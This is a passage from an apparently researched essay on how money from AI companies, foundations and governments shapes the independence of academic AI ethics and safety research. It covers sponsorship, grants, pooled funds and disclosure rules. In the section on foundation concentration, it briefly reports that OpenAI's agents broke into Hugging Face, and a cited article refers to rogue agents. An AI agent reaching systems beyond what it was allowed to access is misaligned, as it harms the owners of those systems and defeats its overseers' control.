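Funded academics keep quiet because of the reaction they expect from the company, which may be harsher than the one they would get. *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, a 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM by the philosophers Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher, suggests that an ethicist should imagine challenging the company she is tied to, both privately and in public, and ask whether it would resist her, do nothing or punish her. An anonymous survey could ask a few hundred funded academics the same question. Their answers would show how much they fear the company's reaction, but not whether that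 fear is justified.

### Conference sponsorship and refusals

Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* reports who sponsored 25 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. Six of the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's DeepMind. None of the ten was a charity or government agency. The National Science Foundation supported five of the conferences, typically giving $15,000 to $25,000 each time, while the largest company sponsors often gave over $50,000.

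That amount would have bought a sponsor of the 2021 conference on human–computer interaction 34 benefits. Top sponsors of such events can get private meeting rooms, lists of attendees interested in jobs and the chance to pay for prizes or student grants. These benefits present the company to every student who attends as a likely and generous employer, though they give it no vote on which papers the conference accepts.

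Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who has helped run several conferences, objected in a comment on the Princeton post that it gave no evidence that companies control conferences. At the conferences he knows, registration fees cover the core costs and company money pays for extras such as student travel, so the conferences could survive without it. This is a good answer to the claim of control, but it is less reassuring for a student who can attend only with a travel grant. Another commenter thought that companies sponsor conferences mainly to recruit people, which would explain most of the 34 benefits.

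The quarrel over Gebru led some researchers and organisations to turn down Google's money. Within days of her departure, Rediet Abebe, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, said that she would refuse it and that more senior academics should speak up. In March 2021 Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University, declined a $60,000 award from the company. FAccT, which had received money from large technology companies every year, suspended Google's sponsorship the same month. Three groups that support under-represented researchers, including Black in AI, which Abebe co-founded, also stopped taking Google's money.

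Abebe conceded that one person might keep a grant from affecting their work, but thought that "in aggregate there's going to be an influence".

But refusals can increase that influence. Google could give Stark's $60,000 to somebody else, who would probably be less critical of Google. If critics refuse company money and everyone else accepts it, industrial selection happens without the company looking for friendly researchers, and the critics need other money to keep up with their funded colleagues. A refusal does less harm, and may do some good, if a foundation or public agency replaces the grant or if the refusal persuades other people to refuse.

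### The charge that funding buys legitimacy

A company might gain from funding an academic even if the money had no effect on her research, because the public trusts universities more than it trusts technology companies. DataEthics' *Who Feeds The Watch Dog?* lists four aims that Abdalla and Abdalla attribute to company funding, starting with a socially responsible image. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues that the money also amplifies some voices at the expense of others, even when no scholar changes her work.

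The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler complained in *Nature* in 2019 that the National Science Foundation was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its selection process by using it for their joint fairness programme. On this view, terms that protect researchers do not protect the public, because a company gets more credit for paying a respected critic than for paying people everyone knows it controls. The critic's presence suggests that the company has nothing to fear from criticism.

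Critics of the Munich gift made the same charge. *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, called the gift a successful piece of marketing by Facebook, which wanted to win back trust. Facebook (2019) said it made the gift because industry alone could not answer the complex problems AI raises. Facebook may have had both motives. Lütge accepted that Facebook's reputation might benefit and saw nothing unethical in that, provided the research also made algorithms fairer or safer for many people.

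His answer depends on what else the improved reputation does. If it only makes Facebook more popular, the public has lost little. If it leads a parliament to drop a law that would have protected more people than the research does, the bargain is bad. Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris who approved of companies investing in ethics research, told Times Higher Education that the money should not count as "absolution" for what they may have done.

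There is much more argument than evidence about this charge. *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* claims that companies gain credibility by funding work on how to reward people "fairly" for their data, but does not measure that credibility. When Facebook funded an ethics institute in Munich, newspapers asked whether the company was trying to buy it, so the funding may not have helped Facebook's reputation. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020, partly because the Partnership had so little influence on its company members. The Partnership may also have lost some of its standing as a result.

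The charge can also become impossible to refute, because critics can say the company bought a funded academic's silence if she keeps quiet and a reputation for tolerance if she speaks. But researchers could test it without secret documents. They could describe the same company to two groups of people, mention its university ethics institute to only one, and ask both whether the government should regulate the company. If the answers were the same, critics would have to explain what the company had gained from funding the institute.

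### The dirty-hands argument

Philosophers say that someone has dirty hands when she does something wrong in order to achieve something good, like a politician who makes a corrupt bargain to win an election and then governs well. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher think AI ethicists who rely on large technology companies face a problem of this kind. They apply the argument to taking a company's money or a job there, and also to publicising one's work on its social network. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

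1. AI does serious harm, and much of it comes from the companies' business models and the laws that allow them, so correcting one product will not remove it.
2. The ethicist wants to reduce the harm, and does not merely want a successful career.
3. To do so she needs money, an audience or access to people with power, and the companies can supply all of these.
4. Accepting this help strengthens the companies or makes them look more respectable. It may also lead her to work on minor technical problems instead of the larger ones.
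5. Stronger and more respectable companies do more harm and are harder to regulate.
6. If she refuses the help, she may have no influence at all.

So the ethicist either supports what she wants to change or risks changing nothing. The three philosophers recommend a mixture of work inside and outside the companies' influence, rather than refusal by every ethicist, and they think outside pressure and government regulation are essential.

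The first premise does not apply to many people in AI safety. A researcher who thinks the main danger is technical, because nobody yet knows how to control very capable systems, may see the company as a partner facing the same problem. In her own view, she does not get dirty hands by taking its money to work on a solution. She would if she thought the danger came from companies racing each other and that the company would use her results to race faster.

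The fourth premise is stronger when applied to attention than to money. An ethicist who attacks a social network on that network gives it something to sell, because her followers see advertisements and leave data behind. A grant costs the company a little money, so it can gain only through her reputation, her results or her restraint. The argument about money therefore depends on the charge about legitimacy, which nobody has tested properly, and on whether grants make people cautious.

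Their appeal to general rules is weaker still. They argue that an ethicist could not want everyone to ally with the companies, because the companies would then grow more powerful and nobody would address the ethical problems effectively. But if everyone refused, there might be no independent person able to examine an unreleased model, and she could not want that either. She could, it seems, want everyone to follow a narrower rule, such as accepting company money only for research that needs the company's help.

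The best argument for accepting company money is that the research often wouldn't happen without it. Companies least like to fund research on power and on how products affect people, and Dietterich thinks academics have to act as a counterweight to industry on these subjects. He credits a few companies with funding such work anyway. If the professor keeps control of the research and could survive losing the grant, every critical paper it funds is one the company would not have written. If the professor refused the money, it would go to a friendlier colleague or back into the product.

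The best argument for refusing company funding is that a critic is useful partly because people believe her. A regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot is dangerous can find plenty of experts with ties to its maker but few without. Each academic who takes the money reduces the number without ties, and even if her findings are honest, the company's opponents have a reason to discount those that favour it. She also cannot be sure that the money has not affected her work, because she cannot know what she would have written without it.

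### A student, a professor and an institute

A doctoral student whose only offer is a studentship funded by an AI company has the strongest case for accepting. If she refuses, she will probably leave research, and the company will offer the place to the next applicant. Hardly anyone will think better of the company for funding one student they have never heard of. The sixth premise is almost certainly true in her case, and the fourth barely applies.

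A PhD student funded by a company is the person least able to criticise it. Her stipend may come up for renewal each year, her supervisor may want to keep the donor happy, and the company may be one of the few employers in her subject. If she expects to lose her funding for publishing a paper that embarrasses the company, she can still write a good thesis on something else, but nobody should count her as an independent critic. It would be unfair to blame her, because it was the university that agreed to the terms.

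A tenured professor with other sources of money is in nearly the opposite position. She can criticise the company and keep her job, so she may be the best person to take its money. She can also refuse the money and stay in research, although refusing may hurt her students more than her. The company benefits from being associated with her, and junior colleagues will notice what she does.

Her decision should depend on what the company can supply that others can't. If she wants to study what happens inside an unreleased model, no other funder can arrange that, so she has a good reason to accept. If she only needs salaries for two students and a public grant would cover them, the company's money adds little to her research, and refusing it gives regulators one more senior expert they can consult without worrying about her funding. Not all professors can refuse, and those with many students to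 support can do so less often than their own salaries suggest.

The argument against accepting company money is strongest for an institute with a respected name. A donor can put that name in a press release, as Facebook did with Munich's, and gain credit with people who will never read the research. The decision also affects staff who had no part in it. Journalists may treat a postdoctoral researcher who joins for the public money as one of the company's academics.

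An institute can bargain in ways that a student cannot, though. It could offer to take the money on condition that the company doesn't advertise the gift, while the institute discloses it in every paper the money supports. A company that mainly wants the research should readily agree. If the company withdraws the offer, the institute has learned that the company was paying to use the institute's name.

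## Is money from foundations and governments more independent?

For academics who turn down company money, the main alternatives are foundations and governments. But several foundations that fund AI safety research got their wealth from technology companies, and some of their donors own shares in companies that build AI. Governments also have industries to promote, and their priorities can change after an election.

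### Whose fortunes pay for AI safety?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known foundation in the field. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient.

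Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008, but in 2021 he invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, led the round, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. All three also fund AI safety research. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled site and a weak source, estimates that Moskovitz owns between 0.8% and 2.5% of Anthropic and says that he moved $500 million of his stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Shares held by a non-profit can't make him richer, but the non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

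Personal ties also link Open Philanthropy to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, before Anthropic hired him, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She and the company's six other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued at $37.8 billion in total in early 2026.

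Coefficient advises wealthy donors as well as making grants, and Smith reports that it is a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That may be true of how Coefficient decides on grants now. But it hopes to attract new donors, and many of the richest own Anthropic shares, so it has a reason not to offend them.

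Most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth seems to come from cryptocurrency. *Politico* reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, had given it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. The Institute also has links to AI companies, since Tallinn is one of its founders and Elon Musk, its main early donor, later started xAI. Yet it requires its doctoral fellows to give up half their pay if they join Anthropic or xAI soon after finishing, so a donor's investments evidently don't settle what a foundation will do.

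Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy fund, is more closely focused on universities. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. Eric Schmidt was also a donor to New America, which removed Barry Lynn after praise for a fine on Google angered Schmidt. He was Google's chairman at the time, so the case doesn't show how he would react to criticism of a company he has left. But it does show that the same person can be behind a family foundation's grants and a company's, and can object to what grantees say.

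Some funds combine company and philanthropic money. The AI Safety Fund, worth just over $10 million, has support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and two other foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation depends more on a single AI company than any of these funders do. Its wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI, which was about 26% when the company reorganised in October 2025.

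In March 2026 Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". A few months later Wojciech Zaremba, head of the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models.

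Zaremba did not divide the sum among the four subjects or name the recipients. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the promised billion. Even the whole sum would be only 13%, although more grants may follow. The Foundation does not appear to have published a figure for safety research at universities. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million in grants for health data, and universities are among the recipients.

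The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate non-profit that operates independently of the company. Legally it is the more powerful of the two, because it appoints the company's directors. But Taylor chairs both boards, and Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and was still working there when the Foundation named him, according to Fortune (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, knows the subject well enough to recognise a weak safety grant, having helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI before he left the company.

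The Foundation deserves credit for choosing to fund research on young people. People are already suing AI companies over chatbots' effects on mental health, and research on those effects could give the plaintiffs evidence. It could also lower the value of the shares that pay for the Foundation's grants. The Foundation's independence will be tested when a researcher it funds publishes evidence that ChatGPT harms mental health and then applies for more money.

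### A fortune from outside technology

The Mellon Foundation's money comes from a family that grew rich through banking, oil and aluminium. In September 2026 it gave Emory University in Atlanta $1.8 million for a network of humanities scholars, computer scientists and community groups, following $1.3 million in 2023. *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (Emory News, 2026) reports that the network has paid for a study of gaps in retraining for workers displaced by AI and helped a tenants' group record unlawful evictions. The new money will cover public events, a full-time project manager and a communications strategy. The universities involved are also planning courses. At Emory, for example, data science students will train a language model on historical texts and study the human decisions this involves.

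Lauren Klein, who leads the network, said that the public is "justifiably skeptical" about the corporate decisions behind AI. She could say this without criticising her donor. Like any large endowment, Mellon probably owns shares in Microsoft and Nvidia, but it would not lose much if a single AI company did badly.

Mellon is not a neutral funder either. In 2020 it announced that it would prioritize social justice in all its grants, and research on evictions fits that aim better than research on monitoring AI agents. An academic who wants to test whether a model deceives its users would probably have a better chance of funding from Schmidt Sciences.

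Mellon's grants are also much smaller than Coefficient's. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, nearly 200 times the Emory award. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Mellon, Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that serves people and communities. That would average $100 million a year, which narrows the gap between ethics and safety funding but doesn't close it.

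### Does one dominant foundation narrow the field?

Coefficient Giving spent $168 million on technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy. In 2025 Coefficient estimated that foundations and other donors spent $9–15 billion a year on climate change, about 20 times as much as on AI safety. That implies a total of $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, and Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37% of it. The EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, another weak, machine-compiled source, puts the share at about 60%. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient admitted that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated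 share" of the money, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

Industrial selection can happen with a foundation's money too. Coefficient has no product that depends on a particular finding. But its grantmakers believe that AI may transform the world within a few years, and they may think that researchers who share this belief have better judgement. Holman and Bruner's simulation gives the same result whether the funder is greedy or sincere.

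A foundation can change direction more easily than a company because it doesn't have to abandon a product. Coefficient says it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more useful, and that it was glad another fund had been supporting it in the meantime.

That example shows why the number of independent funders matters. Suppose a field has only one funder, which wrongly rejects 30% of good proposals. If there were three such funders and each made its mistakes independently, all three would reject the same good proposal only 2.7% of the time. But if the three took advice from the same people, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 30% again. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so counting donors exaggerates how many independent judgements a proposal can get.

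Fewer people now decide on grants within Coefficient, too. To move faster, it has changed its rules so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, the prizewinner who joined OpenAI in July, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. A public agency might take most of a year. Speed is valuable if the important decisions about AI will be made soon, but a mathematician unknown to both the grantmaker and the approver may not get a conversation.

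Universities may not be getting much of the new money. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, is receiving over $70 million and Epoch AI $68 million. None of these is a university. Coefficient does not publish a total for universities, but its public list of grants would allow a rough estimate.

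Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her organisation. Coefficient's grantmakers may instead doubt that a campaign to pause AI will succeed. Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and people sometimes cite this as evidence of independence. It would be better evidence if Coefficient paid for an equally damaging investigation of Anthropic, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

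Good Ventures also declines some projects that Coefficient recommends. Coefficient gives the example of some conservative groups working on AI policy. A university researcher is unlikely to notice this limit unless she works on policy, where the source of a grant can affect who will listen to her.

### How a field comes to share its assumptions

A 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes how a community worried about AI catastrophe keeps itself going. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these support one another. For example, a student might join a reading group, find a forum through it, take a job at a technology company because she wants to do the most good, and then read safety papers by other forum members. At each step she meets people who already think advanced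 AI could be catastrophic.

In 2022 the short-lived FTX Future Fund helped to connect these activities by paying for many of the organisations involved. That September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its estimates of the risks from AI. A community that wanted to suppress doubt would be unlikely to invite disagreement in this way. But contestants had to argue about probabilities that the Fund had chosen, so someone who thought that discrimination by existing systems mattered more had little chance of winning.

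Ahmed and colleagues examine only the AI safety community in depth. AI ethics has its own conferences, mentors and funders, and its researchers may share their assumptions just as widely. The paper also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of argument, because some people joined the AI safety community after finding the case for AI risk convincing and would have done so without a grant. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* goes further and treats the culture that Ahmed and colleagues describe as the driving force behind much current AI research and policy, which a description of one community can't establish.

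### Is AI safety cut off from universities?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that many safety researchers outside universities publish on forums such as LessWrong instead of submitting papers to academic reviewers, and that their funders, colleagues and friends often live in the same few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The AI Alignment Forum normally requires new members to win the trust of existing ones. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the article is one example of a grantee criticising the community its donor supports.

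The main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by studying its internal parts. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover published methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics had joined the field because students needed supervisors and funders needed people to fund. If so, foundation money has led some academics to adapt their work, as company money can. But Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its own interpretability research, so the field has not permanently settled on this approach.

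One defence is that academic review is slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI. Some reviewers also hand the work to ChatGPT. These problems explain why researchers post their results early, but not why some never submit their papers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write academic papers, and were too busy.

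A better defence of the foundations is that much of the early work on AI safety would probably not have happened if they had waited for ordinary reviewers to approve it. Krueger says that until recently most academics considered this research "very fringe", and American federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Berger remembers people telling Open Philanthropy that its interest in AI safety seemed weird.

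This defends how the foundations began, but it doesn't show they should still work that way. Universities, such as Berkeley in 2016, were willing to host the research once somebody else paid for it. Saphra, who is joining the faculty at Boston University, now calls AI safety an extremely hot topic and says academia has plenty of students. Safety research is also growing quickly at large AI conferences, with most of the growth coming from outside the field's own organisations. The charge of insularity therefore fits a group of influential non-profits better than AI safety as a whole, but those non-profits also receive many of the largest grants.

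### Doctoral centres and national institutes

Governments can fund far more students than any AI safety foundation has. In 2019 Britain announced 16 centres for doctoral training in AI, which would take about 1,000 students. UKRI provided £100 million and the universities £23 million. More than 300 partners, including Google, AstraZeneca and Rolls-Royce, promised £78 million in cash or in kind.

That is about £200,000 a student, 39% of it from partners. A student whose university describes her as publicly funded may therefore use a company's data, do a placement there and have one of its staff as an adviser. Not every partner sells AI (a hospital can be a partner, for example), but these students are less separate from industry than "publicly funded" suggests.

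Most of the centres reflected the government's hopes for the economy and public services. Their subjects included medical diagnosis, environmental risk and music. Only two of the 16 had safety or accountability in their titles: one at King's College London and Imperial College London, and one at Bath. In 2023 the government announced another £117 million for 12 centres, including the one at York that offers doctorates in safe AI.

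National AI safety institutes fund narrower projects. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute opened a fund for research at universities and non-profits, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to the institute's *Grants*. The largest grant would cover about one doctoral place at the 2019 price. Proposals must fit the institute's remit, and its staff work with shortlisted applicants to revise them. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, provided the researchers report on agreed milestones. It selected 20 projects for an earlier scheme on risks to systems such as hospitals and financial markets.

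These terms give the institute far more say over a project than Facebook publicly claimed over its institute in Munich. Under Harvard's rules, a project funded on these terms would count as sponsored research. The terms are also easier for a university that can pay salaries while it waits for the money than for a small non-profit that can't. But unlike most company schemes, the institute asks for research that would not otherwise happen. It also has company money to manage, since OpenAI gave $7.5 million to its Alignment Project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

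Politics can change these remits quickly. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so academics who studied unfair treatment by AI systems could no longer expect much support from it. *Wired* reported a month later that the American institute had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the goals it set for outside partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models.

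The US National Science Foundation went further in April 2025, when it cancelled hundreds of grants that no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation and on widening participation in science. No known dispute between an AI company and the academics it funds has been nearly as large. Some researchers at the University of California sued, and a federal judge ordered the government to restore their grants. Academics funded by companies usually lack this remedy, because a company's decision not to renew a gift gives them no grounds to sue.

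Government institutes also struggle to keep their staff, according to Berger. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the British institute and now leads Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient's $160 million. He still works in the field, but the government has to replace him if it wants its own expert.

### Companies, foundations and governments compared

| | AI companies | Foundations | Governments |
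|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Better products, recruitment, reputation and, for some, real concern about risk | The donors' view of what matters most; some donors also own AI shares | Public safety, economic growth and the priorities of whoever is in office |
| Concentration | Several large companies, each with its own interests | One very large funder in AI safety; more evenly spread in AI ethics | Usually a few agencies in each country |
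| Staying power | Can end when the company changes strategy | Often lasts for years, but the newest fortunes depend on AI share prices | Doctoral centres run for years; a new government can change or cancel other grants |
| Freedom to criticise | Usually free to publish, but hoping for renewal | Free to criticise most companies; harder to criticise the donor's own investments or beliefs | Free to criticise companies; riskier to study what the government dislikes |

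A researcher's freedom therefore depends on whom she wants to criticise. If she thinks Google's products are unsafe, she is probably better off with money from Mellon or UKRI than from Google. If she thinks fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated, she may be more comfortable with money from an AI company than from a foundation whose staff share those fears. An American who studies misinformation might now prefer money from a company or a foundation to money from her own government.

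Foundation money may also be less independent of company money than it appears. *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, a TNW article, points out that the next wave of donations will come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Berger thinks this wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public and their owners give as one forecast assumes. If AI shares fell sharply, the companies and these donors would both have less to spend.

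TNW argues that if the shares fell, the money for checking AI systems would shrink just as the need for it grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fell. If customers had found AI less useful than they had hoped, there might be less to check. If an AI system had caused a disaster, governments would urgently want independent experts, but many of those experts' salaries would depend on the shares that had just lost value.

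## Which rules would protect independence, and do they work?

Every funder has its own interests, so a university that wants independent research needs rules as well as carefully chosen donors. Few people have tested such rules in AI research. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where people have argued about company money for much longer.

### Disclosure

Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a professor, but it does not directly protect any of the three freedoms. Naming her funder in a footnote makes her no freer to choose her question, publish the answer or criticise the company. Having to name the funder may, however, discourage her from taking money that she would be embarrassed to declare.

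Medical journals commonly ask authors to list their financial ties from the previous three years. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a similar rule in 2020. But NeurIPS reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them, so authors declare their ties only in the final version. The reviewers therefore don't know who paid for the work either.

Many authors ignore disclosure rules or misread them. In social media research, fewer than half of the papers with company ties disclosed any. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* counted more than a thousand people on Meta's public list of award winners and fellows, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison is rough, since one winner may publish nothing and another five papers. Some authors named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests,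 apparently because they didn't think the funding mattered.

The same paper proposes that journals ask about ties more than once, audit old papers, retract those whose authors failed to disclose, and share a database of ties. The database would still depend on what academics know about their own funding. Since 2013, the United States has instead required drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors for a public register. AI companies could report their grants to universities in the same way.

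Disclosure changes what some readers believe. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as the funder as when it named the National Institutes of Health. But the doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as heavily as sloppy ones, so an honest academic loses as much credibility as a biased one. Disclosure seems to affect peer reviewers less. In a study published in 2019 by Leslie John and colleagues, an emergency medicine journal showed authors' declarations of interests to a randomly chosen group of reviewers but not to the others. The declarations made no significant difference to the reviewers' ratings.

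Disclosure can also make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. Those who had to disclose this suggested about $24 on average, compared with about $20 from those who kept it secret, perhaps because they felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. But in a later study by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, and they were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. If academics behave the same way, disclosure will work better for tenured professors who can refuse the money than for students with only one offer.

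### The Alignment Project

A company can also pay into a fund and let someone else choose the researchers. This protects academics' freedom to criticise the company, because they don't need its goodwill, but they can choose their questions freely only within the fund's subject.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the largest such fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers. Amazon would provide up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that also contributed. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to over £27 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the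 total, but gives no figure for Microsoft or Anthropic.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, and its staff helped those applicants improve their proposals. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60. The staff member who had helped an applicant could not sit on the final panel. This rule is sensible because people tend to like proposals they have worked on.

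According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's money does not influence this process and only lets the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is easy to believe for the first round, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant, so nobody could have written a proposal to please the company. At the average of about £450,000 a project, OpenAI's money paid for roughly twelve projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded.

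In a later round, however, a company that joined before applications opened could influence which projects were chosen, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Applicants would know that the company was one of the funders.

Some people with ties to companies or grant recipients also advise the fund. UK AISI says that its expert advisers guide the Project's direction and research focus, but does not say that they choose which projects win grants. The advisers include Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant in the first round. None of this shows favouritism. UK AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts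 of interest into account, and excluding everyone with a tie would leave the fund few experts to consult. OpenAI's assurance covers the choice of projects, but companies could have more influence over which subjects the fund prioritises.

The Alignment Project's terms do not guarantee winners the freedom to publish. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on the project and on who was paying. The strictest limits will probably fall on start-ups that take venture capital through the scheme, but the answer does not exempt universities. Winners own what they invent, but the Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, who could in principle include the companies that paid into the fund.

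The Project is also a poor way to pay for doctorates. It recommends projects of six months to two years and will not cover a full four-year PhD. It pays the university rather than the researcher, and the grant ends if she moves to another university.

The British government promised a second round for summer 2026. By mid-August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and nothing suggests that a company caused the change, but an academic who had planned to apply that summer had to look elsewhere for funding, possibly to a company.

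### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began with a stronger separation between donors and grants. Its company and philanthropic donors had a non-profit, the Meridian Institute, run it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund, so an association of the companies now manages money meant partly for independent tests of their models.

The announcement of the takeover also named 11 grantees, which were chosen from over 100 proposals and together won more than $5 million. Four were universities: Caltech, Illinois, Toronto and Morgan State. Their projects deal with biological threats, cybersecurity and the behaviour of AI agents. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. It may have too little money for anything broader, but the companies' own association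 will now decide which obstacles are urgent.

No company had to break a promise for this separation to end. The intermediary closed, and apparently nothing obliged the donors to find another.

### Can a fund be independent if it needs the next gift?

A pooled fund moves the worry about renewal from the academic to the people who run the fund. Its director, like a professor, may hesitate to support a study that would embarrass a company she expects to give again. But she is in a better position than the professor because she can point to rules, and an awkward project attracts less attention among sixty than among two.

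Her position depends mostly on what would happen if a donor left. The Alignment Project would keep about four-fifths of its money if OpenAI left, and it would still have governments and foundations if all its company backers did. The AI Safety Fund also has philanthropic donors, but its company donors manage it, so it can't defy them.

Companies could reduce their influence over a fund by committing money for five years and giving up the right to score applications. But if the fund needs them to renew their gifts after that, its subject still has to be acceptable to them. Such a fund can be independent in picking this year's winners, but much less so in choosing the topic of the next competition.

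### Endowments and contracts

Paying in advance protects the freedom to criticise, because a company cannot withdraw money that a university already has. At Minnesota's 4.5% payout rate, a studentship that costs $50,000 a year needs an endowment of about $1.1 million. Prepaying a single five-year doctorate costs only $250,000 and protects that student just as well. A fellowship like Mace AI's at Virginia, which comes up for renewal after a year, would be much safer for its holder if the company deposited all the money at the start.

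Paying for a post in advance does not protect its independence when the university wants something else from the same donor. Joan Donovan's complaint against Harvard concerned a gift to another part of the university, which no clause in her own funding agreement could have covered.

Publication clauses protect the second freedom, and a medical case shows why their wording matters. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at a children's hospital in Toronto, signed a trial agreement that let the drug company Apotex control what she disclosed until a year after the trial. When she wanted to warn patients about a risk she believed she had found, Apotex stopped the trials and threatened to sue. She warned them anyway and published her findings in 1998. The University of Toronto was hoping for a large donation from Apotex at the time. In 2001 the university and its teaching hospitals adopted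 rules against clauses like the one Olivieri had signed.

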